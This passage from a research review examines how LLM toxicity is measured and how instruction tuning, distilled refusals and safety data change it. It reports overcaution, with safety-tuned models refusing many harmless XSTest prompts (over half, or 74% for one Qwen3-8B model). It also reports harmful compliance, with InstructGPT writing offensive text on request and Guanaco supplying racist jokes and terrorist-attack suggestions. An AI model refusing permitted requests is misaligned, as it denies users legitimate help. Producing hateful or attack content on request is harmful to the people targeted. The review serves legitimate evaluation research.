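| *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* | 1 | 2% |

The real figure for three continuations would probably be closer to 2%, because Saglam and Kalogerias sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the three nearly identical.

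Measured toxicity also depends on the choice of prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses only 1,200 prompts, all toxic, and runs them under three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text): one to simply continue, one to be toxic, and one not to produce toxic output. An average over these conditions would be barely comparable to a score on the original test.

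The cut-off for counting text as toxic also varies. Most studies use 0.5, but Hartmann and colleagues found that some use others, such as 0.7, often without reporting them. Gehman and colleagues' paper defines text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more, while their code counts only scores above 0.5. This difference should rarely change a result.

Prompt format is a bigger problem when comparing base and tuned models. *Camels in a Changing Climate* gives base models the raw ToxiGen prompt and stops them at the first new line. It gives tuned models the same prompt inside a chat template, with a request to complete it, and lets them write up to 512 tokens. The comparison is realistic because people normally use each kind of model this way. But some of the difference in toxicity may come from the template and the request, and finding out requires testing the tuned model on raw text as well.

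Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, tested how much the task alone can change measured toxicity. They gave five tuned models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, first in the usual way and then with an instruction to summarise the text. On toxic prompts, the share of outputs that Perspective classified as toxic rose for four of the five models, in one case from 5.9% to 24.4%. A faithful summary of an insult tends to repeat it, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the models became more hostile.

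Even the same set-up can give different results a year later, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without always announcing it. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of the 37 models in HELM. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs, although its outputs hadn't changed. A researcher who compares a new model's scores with an old model's published scores may therefore credit the new model with an improvement that came from retraining the classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this by rerunning and rescoring every method they compared.

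### What the scores miss

Toxicity classifiers tend to rely on particular words, so they can miss toxic statements that lack those words and flag harmless ones that contain them. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of a statement that a group was bred for little besides sports and entertainment, which existing classifiers rated as harmless. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it also gave overly high scores to African-American English, reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. Outside English, Perspective can score abuse too low. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

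A classifier that scores only the continuation also lacks context. If a prompt asks whether immigrants deserve fewer rights than other people and the model answers "Yes, obviously," the classifier scores only two inoffensive words. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so it would miss an insult near the end of a long answer. That limit hardly matters for continuations of 20 tokens, but it does for the responses of several hundred tokens that chat models often write.

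Refusals and very short replies get low toxicity scores on both RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen because they contain almost nothing objectionable. With a 20-token limit, a chat model might also use much of its output on a polite introduction.

A low toxicity score doesn't show that the model refused. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used Perspective to score responses in which models had complied with requests for hate speech. The scores varied widely, and some were low. Tests for refusal and toxicity are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

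False alarms distort the measurement most when toxic text is rare. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a random 2% of harmless continuations. With 25 samples per prompt, a model that never writes anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 40%. If 2% of a model's continuations were toxic and the classifier caught all of them, its toxicity probability would be 64%. Training that removed all of that toxicity would therefore appear to reduce it by little more than a third.

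### How well software agrees with people

People disagree about what is toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues had three people rate each of 792 ToxiGen statements, and all three chose the same category (toxic, ambiguous or non-toxic) for only 55% of them. Human ratings are still the best available reference, but the average of many people's ratings is much more reliable than one person's.

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgments of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs, which are the kind of text the test uses it for. Recent results are less favourable. *Optimus* (2025) tested Perspective on toxic conversations and reports an average F1 of 70%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. F1 combines the share of toxic messages a classifier catches with the share of the messages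 it flags that are toxic. On a benchmark in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Perspective's accuracy was no better than chance.

Classifiers also disagree with one another. Gugg and colleagues ran four of them on the same outputs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On outputs from RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier had a kappa of 0.33, which is low for two classifiers that are both meant to detect toxic language. No other pair exceeded 0.08, but this is less concerning because the other two classifiers detect refusals and compliance with harmful requests rather than toxicity.

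Many researchers now give a language model written instructions and have it rate the text. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), a model and three game researchers labelled 100 chat messages. The model agreed with the researchers about as much as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.55 among the researchers).

In a larger comparison, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had fifteen people rate each of 521 machine-written sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. Ten recent models rated the same sentences under 12 combinations of instructions and rating scale. The models' average ratings were typically within 0.16 points of the human average. Perspective was 0.82 points too low, and Detoxify, an open classifier, was 1.03 points too low. Part of that gap probably comes from stretching Perspective's 0-to-1 score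 onto the 7-point scale. People can reasonably give a mildly rude sentence a 3, but Perspective can score it near the bottom because it is unlikely to count as toxic.

The judges were less accurate on individual sentences, where most combinations were off by more than half a point on average. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". Averaging ratings from three different models cut the error by about a third.

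Smaller judges can disagree badly with human raters. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared open models' ratings of customer-service chatbots with people's ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With a short description of the scale, Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.40 on toxicity, which is worse than chance, and Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54. With the full guidelines that the human raters had received, Qwen scored 0.76 and Llama 0.64. Llama had partly reversed the scale when given the short description, since flipping those ratings raised its agreement to 0.39. A study that uses a model judge therefore needs to publish the judge's instructions and check some of its ratings against people's.

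### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives February 2026 as the deadline for new requests to use it and offers no help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

No single replacement has become standard. Detoxify is free to download and won't change unexpectedly, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions and warn that it marks profanity as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, which would recreate the problem Pozzobon and colleagues found. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that apply a written policy, so their results depend on who writes it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend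 human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and calibrated scores.

Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which researchers can use to compare a new classifier with Perspective. But researchers won't be able to get Perspective scores for new models' outputs, so to compare a model released in 2027 with GPT-3, they will have to score both models' outputs with the same new tool.

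## Are the responses less toxic after this training?

InstructGPT's responses were less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful language, about equally toxic when it gave no such instruction, and far more toxic when it asked for offensive language. More recent open models, once tuned for public use, produce less toxic text than their base versions, even when the prompt doesn't ask for politeness. But their developers also train them specifically to avoid harmful output, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from instruction tuning.

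### InstructGPT under three instructions

Ouyang and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and ran each one in three ways: on its own, after a request for a "polite, respectful, and unbiased" completion, and after a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". Each model continued the prompt by always picking the most likely token, and Perspective scored the result. The table gives the average scores of the 175-billion-parameter models:

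| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning without pre-training text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

In the paper's best-known toxicity result, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful. Its average toxicity score was only 16% lower (0.196 versus 0.233). The two figures can differ because the number of toxic outputs depends only on which responses cross a cut-off. With no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when both were told to be offensive, its toxicity score was 40% higher.

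The toxicity scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The researchers sampled prompts evenly across the toxicity scale, so their sample has a larger share of very toxic prompts than the full dataset, which they note inflates the absolute scores.

The simplest explanation for all three results is that InstructGPT did what the prompt asked. The gap between a model's offensive and respectful scores roughly measures how strongly it responds to the two instructions. This gap was 0.052 for GPT-3 and 0.204 for InstructGPT, about four times as large. It was only 0.057 for the model trained on demonstrations alone, so nearly all of the increase appeared in the later stages of training.

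GPT-3's toxicity score barely changed when the prompt included the instruction to be respectful (0.231 without it, 0.233 with it). The 25% figure therefore compares a model that could follow the instruction with one that mostly couldn't. A few worked examples of respectful completions might have helped GPT-3, as examples did in the tests of instruction following, but the toxicity tests didn't include any.

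Smaller models show a similar pattern, except that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was barely more toxic than GPT-3 of the same size when told to be offensive, scoring 0.263 against 0.250. It followed the respectful instruction well, scoring 0.179. The 6-billion-parameter version scored 0.204 when told to be respectful and 0.512 when told to be offensive, the highest toxicity score in the comparison.

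More toxic prompts normally led to more toxic continuations. But when instructed to use offensive language, InstructGPT reliably wrote very toxic text even after fairly innocuous prompts.

### How this fits the paper's main claim

The abstract of the InstructGPT paper reports "reductions in toxic output generation" without mentioning that they depend on the instruction. The introduction is more careful, describing the improvement as small and giving the 25% figure only for respectful prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the models' greatest limitation may be that they usually follow harmful instructions, and cite the offensive-language result as an example.

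The improvement is useful even though it depends on the prompt asking for respectful language, because a company that builds a product on such a model usually writes part of the prompt itself and can include that request every time. The request had no measurable effect on GPT-3, but it made InstructGPT's responses somewhat less toxic. A user who can add their own instructions may still be able to push the model toward toxic responses.

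Labellers marked whether each response to customers' prompts denigrated a protected group or contained sexual or violent content. Such responses were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences between the models, so InstructGPT might have been somewhat more or less toxic than GPT-3 in ordinary use.

### What people thought of the responses

Perspective's scores could have been misleading, so the researchers also had labellers rate responses to 1,729 of the prompts, with and without the respectful instruction. The labellers rated how toxic each response was, how toxic it was relative to what they would expect from the prompt, and how plausible it was as a continuation.

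Human raters, like Perspective, found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without it. They also found every model, including GPT-3, less toxic on average than they would have expected from the prompt. They didn't rate responses to the offensive instruction, so the evidence for that condition comes from Perspective alone.

The labellers rated the demonstration-only model's continuations as the least toxic but also the least plausible, and ranked them last overall. They were supposed to rank the less toxic of two plausible continuations higher, so the model's low rank suggests that many of its continuations made little sense. Ouyang and colleagues think it may have produced very short or degenerate text. That would partly explain its low toxicity, since such text has less room for offensive content.

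### Why the training made toxicity depend on the request

Labellers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when they judged responses for training. The later stages of training therefore rewarded the model for writing a good insult when a prompt asked for one.

The training data also contained few examples of users asking the model to be careful. Labellers found an explicit safety constraint in only 0.4% of the prompts used to train the reward model and 0.3% of those used for demonstrations. They found sensitive content in 6.9% and 0.9% respectively. InstructGPT therefore probably learned to follow the respectful instruction mainly from following other kinds of instructions, which makes that result more impressive. It may have learned to follow offensive instructions in the same way.

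Ouyang and colleagues left refusals for later work partly because risks differ between products, so developers would probably want to choose what a model refuses. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down harmless requests. InstructGPT is therefore a fairly good test of training that improves instruction following but does little to reduce toxicity directly, and its responses did not become less toxic when it was given no instruction.

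### Measured bias did not fall

A model can avoid abusive language and still favour stereotypes. The researchers tested this with two sets of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. In one Winogender pair, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to the two versions. If these are $p$ and $1-p$ after scaling them to add up to 1, the score is the entropy:

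$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model with no preference has an entropy of 1 bit, and a model that is certain of one version has an entropy of 0. On this measure, lower scores mean more bias:

| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, none | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, be respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, none | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |
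| CrowS-Pairs, be respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.243 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT's scores almost exactly matched GPT-3's. Instructing InstructGPT to give a respectful, unbiased completion made it more biased by this measure. On CrowS-Pairs, the change from 0.413 to 0.243 is like going from a 92% to a 96% preference for one sentence.

These scores are weak evidence of prejudice because entropy doesn't measure which sentence the model chooses. A model that always chose the sentence that contradicts the stereotype would look completely biased. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the tuned models became more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypical. Still, the results don't support the idea that this training reduces bias along with toxicity.

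### Base models and the versions that developers release

InstructGPT is one family of models from one company. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared four open base models from Meta and Google with the tuned versions those companies released. It used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same dataset with very high scores for severe toxicity, and 100 each targeting race, gender, age and religion.

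Each model wrote one response of up to 50 tokens, again by always choosing the most likely token. A hate-speech classifier then labelled the response. This classifier looks for abuse aimed at characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, so general swearing may not count. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic responses from the base model and then from the tuned one, with the four topics combined in the last column:

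| Model | All prompts | Random | Severely toxic | Four topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 / 6.3 | 2.2 / 2.8 | 15.2 / 7.8 | 11.5 / 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 / 4.1 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 14.0 / 7.2 | 6.5 / 4.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 / 1.1 | 1.3 / 0.5 | 8.7 / 1.5 | 4.8 / 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.2 | 10.4 / 1.1 | 9.8 / 0.5 |

The tuned version was less toxic overall in all four pairs. The reduction ranged from about a third for Llama-2-7B to about 90% for Gemma-2-2B. Hawkins and colleagues also used a Bayesian analysis to compare the classifier's raw scores and found a credible difference for every pair.

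Llama-2's improvement came entirely from the severely toxic prompts, where toxic responses fell from 152 to 78. On the other 1,400 prompts, they rose slightly, from 68 to 72. The tuned Llama-2 did worse on random prompts and on prompts about race (from 11% to 12% toxic responses) and gender (7% to 15%), but better on prompts about age and religion. Llama-3.1 improved on most subsets but got worse on religion, where toxic responses rose from 4% to 9%.

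Many of these increases may be due to chance. Each topic has only 100 prompts, so one response changes the result by a percentage point, and the study makes 24 such comparisons. But the Llama-2 results show that the overall rate can fall without progress on some kinds of prompts, especially when the test deliberately includes many extreme ones.

### Why these pairs can't isolate instruction tuning

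Comparing the tuned models with their base models measures the effect of everything a developer did after pre-training, not just instruction tuning. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the documentation for Gemma, Llama 3 and Phi-3, a family of small models from Microsoft, describes fine-tuning and other steps to improve safety. A developer might, for instance, add examples of polite refusals or train the model to prefer harmless responses.

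There are some hints that the safety training matters a lot. InstructGPT, which wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, was no less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt didn't ask for respectful output. Hawkins and colleagues found that further tuning on ordinary instructions made most of the developers' models more toxic again, which would be surprising if instruction tuning alone reliably lowered toxicity. These results don't settle the matter, because the studies used different models and tests, and the extra tuning started from models that already had safety training.

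It is also unclear how many of the tuned models' responses were polite continuations and how many were refusals, which score low on toxicity too. Part of the drop in toxicity could therefore have come from models refusing to do what users asked.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies also find lower toxicity in tuned models, but the rates are sometimes still very high. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested two pairs of base and tuned models on prompts from DecodingTrust, a collection of safety tests that reuses prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On non-toxic prompts, tuning cut the toxicity probability from 20.3% to 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.7% to 4.7% for Mistral 7B. On toxic prompts, the probability fell from 98.8% to 62.8% for Llama and from 99.5% to 79.3% for Mistral.

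This measure is probably the usual share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, although the researchers describe it as an average toxicity score. It can't be an average, because Llama's average on toxic prompts would then be 0.99, which is higher than its expected maximum score of 0.84.

If so, the results for toxic prompts understate the improvement, because this measure changes little when toxicity is very high. If the researchers took 25 samples per prompt, as Gehman and colleagues did, and all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce toxic continuations, Llama's fall from 98.8% to 62.8% would mean that the share of toxic continuations fell from about 16% to 4%.

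Tuned models also sometimes produce abuse and a refusal in the same response. In one published example, the prompt ended partway through an obscene insult. The model finished the insult and then added, "I can't engage with that kind of language."

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, ran what they call a stress test on four tuned models. They let the models continue 4,000 ToxiGen prompts, many of them hateful. Perspective scored more than a third of the responses as toxic:

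| Tuned model | Toxic responses |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% |

In an example from the paper, the prompt contained two demeaning statements about Native Americans, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added three more. These figures show that tuned models can still be very toxic, but not whether tuning made them more or less toxic, because the study gives no toxicity rates for base models.

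Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote many toxic statements even though it seems able to recognise hateful text. When asked to label 10,000 ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless, it had an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.734 for its base model, which wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless statements. The near-perfect score is surprising because people disagreed with many of the dataset's labels, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, the tuned model was much better than its base model at identifying toxic statements.

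Three of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so it is possible to see how much the result for one model depends on the test:

| Study | Prompts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Random | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Severely toxic | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu | Non-toxic | 20.3% | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu | Toxic | 98.8% | 62.8% |
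| Zhang, Jiang and Zou | ToxiGen | Not tested | 39.5% |

Tuning lowered the rate of toxic responses in all four comparisons with the base model, by between 36% and 87%. The tuned model's rate ranges from 1% to 63%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the prompts, but the classifiers and counting methods also differ. Hawkins and colleagues counted only hate speech in a single response, which helps explain why their rate was only 7.2% even on severely toxic prompts.

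Telling tuned models to avoid toxic language helps only somewhat. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, a group of tuned models given toxic prompts had an average Perspective score of 17.7% under a neutral system prompt and 13.5% under one that prohibited toxic output, a reduction of about a quarter. These percentages are average scores, not the share of responses that were toxic. Even harmless text usually scores above zero, which limits how far the average can fall.

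### What developers report about the leading models

These 2026 figures all come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Comparable figures for the largest models are harder to find. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found no toxicity evaluation in the developers' reports on Qwen3 or Claude Opus 4.6, although the Claude report covered other aspects of safety.

Developers now tend to test whether responses break their rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on difficult conversations, based on real usage, that earlier models didn't handle well. OpenAI introduced such tests because its models had come close to the top score on the older, standard ones. The main measure is the share of responses that OpenAI's safety policies allow, and the company tests the model without the extra filters that protect its products.

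GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all of these tests. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, so it didn't improve simply by refusing more often. In a separate test that combined text with images, Astra did worse than Sol on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results can't be converted into a toxicity rate, because a polite response may break the rules by helping someone plan an attack, and a rude joke may be allowed. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The results also compare two fully trained models, so they measure progress between releases but don't show how toxic GPT-6 Astra's base model would have been on the same prompts.

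## Which training data lowers toxicity?

Ordinary instruction data often leaves a model about as toxic as before. The largest reductions come mostly from training on responses written by models that already had safety training, probably because these responses include polite refusals. *How Far Can Camels Go* provides the best evidence, comparing twelve public instruction datasets on the same base models. Models tuned from the same base differ only in their training data, unlike the base and tuned versions that companies release.

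### Twelve datasets on one base model

The researchers converted all twelve datasets to the same chat format and used each one to tune LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta. They then had each model continue ToxiGen's lists of hateful statements. To measure how well the models followed instructions, they used AlpacaEval. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from Davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the tested model. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA:

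| Training data | Who wrote the responses | Average response (tokens) | Toxic continuations | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 82.6% | Not tested |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 68 | 92.0% | 15.8% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Dolly | Employees of Databricks | 91 | 78.9% | 13.7% |
| SuperNI | Academic datasets | 39 | 77.3% | 4.2% |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 31 | 61.4% | 3.2% |
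| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 58.1% | 21.9% |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 24 | 55.7% | 8.4% |
| CoT | Academic datasets with written-out reasoning | 53 | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 41.2% | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 213 | 5.2% | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 358 | 2.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 1.2% | 63.1% |

Two datasets made LLaMA more toxic, and two others lowered its toxicity by only about five points or less. Training on instructions and responses therefore does not reliably lower toxicity by much. Code-Alpaca, the worst of the twelve datasets, consists of programming tasks, so it probably has few examples of how to respond to abuse. But it teaches a model to complete its prompt, which in this test is a list of hateful statements.

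The most informative comparison is between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which contain the same 52,002 instructions, so the prompts can't explain a difference in toxicity. Davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's responses, and GPT-4 wrote GPT4-Alpaca's. Switching to GPT-4's responses cut toxicity from 58.1% to 1.2%, and from 63.2% to 3.9% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

The three datasets that lowered toxicity most also led to the highest win rates, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between lower toxicity and better instruction following. But the win rates partly reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. Among the other nine datasets, win rates predicted toxicity poorly. For example, Code-Alpaca's win rate and toxicity were both more than twice CoT's.

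### The same data on other base models

The researchers also combined seven of the datasets: Flan V2, CoT, Dolly, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. This mixture almost eliminated toxic continuations from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, but it worked much less well on some other models:

| Base model | Toxic continuations before tuning | After tuning on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
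| LLaMA 7B | 85.4% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 82.6% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 30B | 85.7% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | 85.4% | 7.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.3% | 39.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 85.7% | 18.7% |
| OPT 6.7B | 83.3% | 53.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82.7% | 56.9% |

The base models were about equally toxic before tuning, so their starting points don't explain the range from 0.1% to 56.9%. LLaMA-2 learned to follow instructions better than LLaMA from the same data, and it may also have been more likely to continue a hateful list when asked. Instruction following can't fully explain the differences in toxicity, though, because OPT and Pythia followed instructions worst and were the most toxic.

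Results for single datasets also varied with model size. After training on Open Assistant, toxicity was 39.2% at 7 billion parameters and 5.2% at 13 billion. Between the same two sizes, it fell from 77.2% to 41.2% with Baize and rose from 35.8% to 55.7% with Unnatural Instructions. The study gives one result for each combination of model and data, so some of these differences may be chance, and the order of the datasets in the middle of the first table means little. The results for ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca are more convincing because these datasets worked at both sizes. ShareGPT also left toxicity below 1% at 30 and 65 billion parameters.

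Even with 500 prompts for each targeted group, the toxicity rate for a single group can vary greatly between models. On prompts about Native Americans, the model tuned on Dolly wrote toxic continuations 1.2% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 97.2% at 13 billion. Prompts about the same group are probably similar, and the program always picked the most likely token, so one tendency in a model could determine whether hundreds of its responses were toxic.

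Mixing datasets can also dilute the effect of a good one. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a smaller mixture of Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant, which people had written or compiled without help from OpenAI's models. Open Assistant supplied about 14% of the examples. The model was toxic 76.9% of the time, whereas training on Open Assistant alone had lowered the figure to 5.2%.

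### Copied refusals

Training one model on another's responses, called distillation, can pass on the first model's polite tone and refusals as well as its answers. If ChatGPT politely declines to write an insult, a model trained on that conversation may learn to decline too. The new model's developers then get some of the benefit of OpenAI's safety training without collecting safety data themselves.

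In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens from public collections of ChatGPT's responses. The more of this data they used, the less toxic the models' continuations of RealToxicityPrompts were, as scored by Perspective. The researchers attribute the improvement to the models learning to abstain as ChatGPT does.

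Knowledge didn't transfer in the same way. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after this training. Refusing may be easier to copy because it doesn't require new facts.

Human preference data gives similar results. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) tested Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose the better of two responses. GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models trained on the full dataset were clearly less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than models trained on only the Helpful part.

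In *How Far Can Camels Go*, two 13-billion-parameter models wrote toxic continuations less often than their teachers. The rate was 2.5% for the model tuned on ShareGPT and 1.2% for the one tuned on GPT4-Alpaca, compared with 27.7% for ChatGPT and 10.6% for GPT-4. The researchers suspect that their models overfitted to refusals and turned down anything even moderately toxic. This is plausible, but they don't report how many of the nontoxic continuations were refusals.

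Training on a safe model's responses isn't always enough to prevent toxicity. ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversations in Baize, but the models tuned on them were still toxic 41.2% and 77.2% of the time. One likely reason is that ChatGPT, when playing the user, rarely made requests that it would have to refuse. The real users in ShareGPT's conversations probably made such requests more often.

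### Style, length and the chat template

A model can copy the style of its training data as well as the refusals. The three datasets that lowered toxicity most also have the longest responses. A model trained on long, conversational answers may comment on a list of hateful statements instead of adding to it. Gudibande and colleagues' models learned both ChatGPT's style and its caution. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most training data did so 81% of the time. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of refusals from that of style.

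Response length alone is a weak explanation for lower toxicity. Among the nine datasets with shorter responses, longer responses went with slightly higher toxicity (correlation 0.15). Short responses can also teach a model to refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) cut the safety explanations in the training data to a single sentence, about 98 characters on average, and models trained on them still rejected nearly all harmful requests. But those were direct requests for help with harmful acts, which differ from prompts to continue a hateful list.

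The chat template can't explain the differences in toxicity between the twelve datasets, because every tuned model received its prompts in the same template. It could still have affected the comparison with the base model, which received only the raw text. But the models tuned on Code-Alpaca and Self-Instruct didn't become less toxic, which suggests that the template doesn't greatly reduce toxicity by itself.

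Copied refusals are the most likely main cause of the large drops in toxicity, and a conversational style probably contributes too. To test this properly, researchers could remove only the refusals from ShareGPT and retrain the model.

### Why Open Assistant is an exception

Open Assistant is the only human-written dataset that greatly reduced toxicity, at least on the larger model. Dolly is also human-written but barely reduced it, so human authorship alone doesn't explain Open Assistant's effect.

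The instructions given to Open Assistant's writers are a better explanation. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the project. They were asked to write polite, "safety-aware" replies, warn users about dangerous activities, and turn down requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. They could also label messages as hate speech, which moderators then reviewed. In effect, the volunteers were writing safety data as well as ordinary instruction data.

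Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, reached a similar conclusion about Guanaco, which other researchers had tuned on part of Open Assistant. Guanaco gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for LLaMA tuned on Alpaca. Guanaco's system prompt included an instruction to answer politely, which may have contributed to the difference. Guanaco still supplied lists of racist jokes and suggestions for planning a terrorist attack.

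Some of the Open Assistant data may also be distilled from other models. Kilcher and colleagues tried to exclude copied responses but acknowledge that some volunteers may have entered text by automated means. If volunteers pasted in ChatGPT's answers, the dataset is less of an exception than it appears.

### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues also tested the effect of deliberately adding refusals to the training data. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, then trained two sizes of LLaMA and one Falcon model.

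The safety examples began as questions from an Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to provoke harmful responses. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal, so this data is distilled too. For example, it turned a question about the worst insult into a request for a list of insults, and its response declined to use insulting language.

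Harm scores from a purpose-built reward model and from OpenAI's moderation service started to fall with only 100 safety examples in the training data. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, about 2% to 5% of the data, were enough for a substantial drop. Both scores are averages, so they don't show what share of the responses was still harmful. Much of the harm tested, such as advice on breaking the law, was not toxicity in the usual sense, although one test set consisted of 178 instructions related to hate speech.

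Adding safety examples didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. LLaMA's win rate on part of AlpacaEval was 30.2% without them, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000. These differences are within the margin of error.

The wording of the training prompts mattered, though. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. Similarly, a model trained without safety data would usually reject a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but would write an argument for it when told to.

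### Refusing harmless requests

Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 prompts from XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", that are harmless but resemble dangerous requests. Models trained with more safety examples were needlessly cautious more often, and with 2,000 examples this happened on more than half of the prompts. The problem didn't show up on AlpacaEval, presumably because few of its instructions look dangerous.

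The same problem can be more extreme in newer models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe responses on broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

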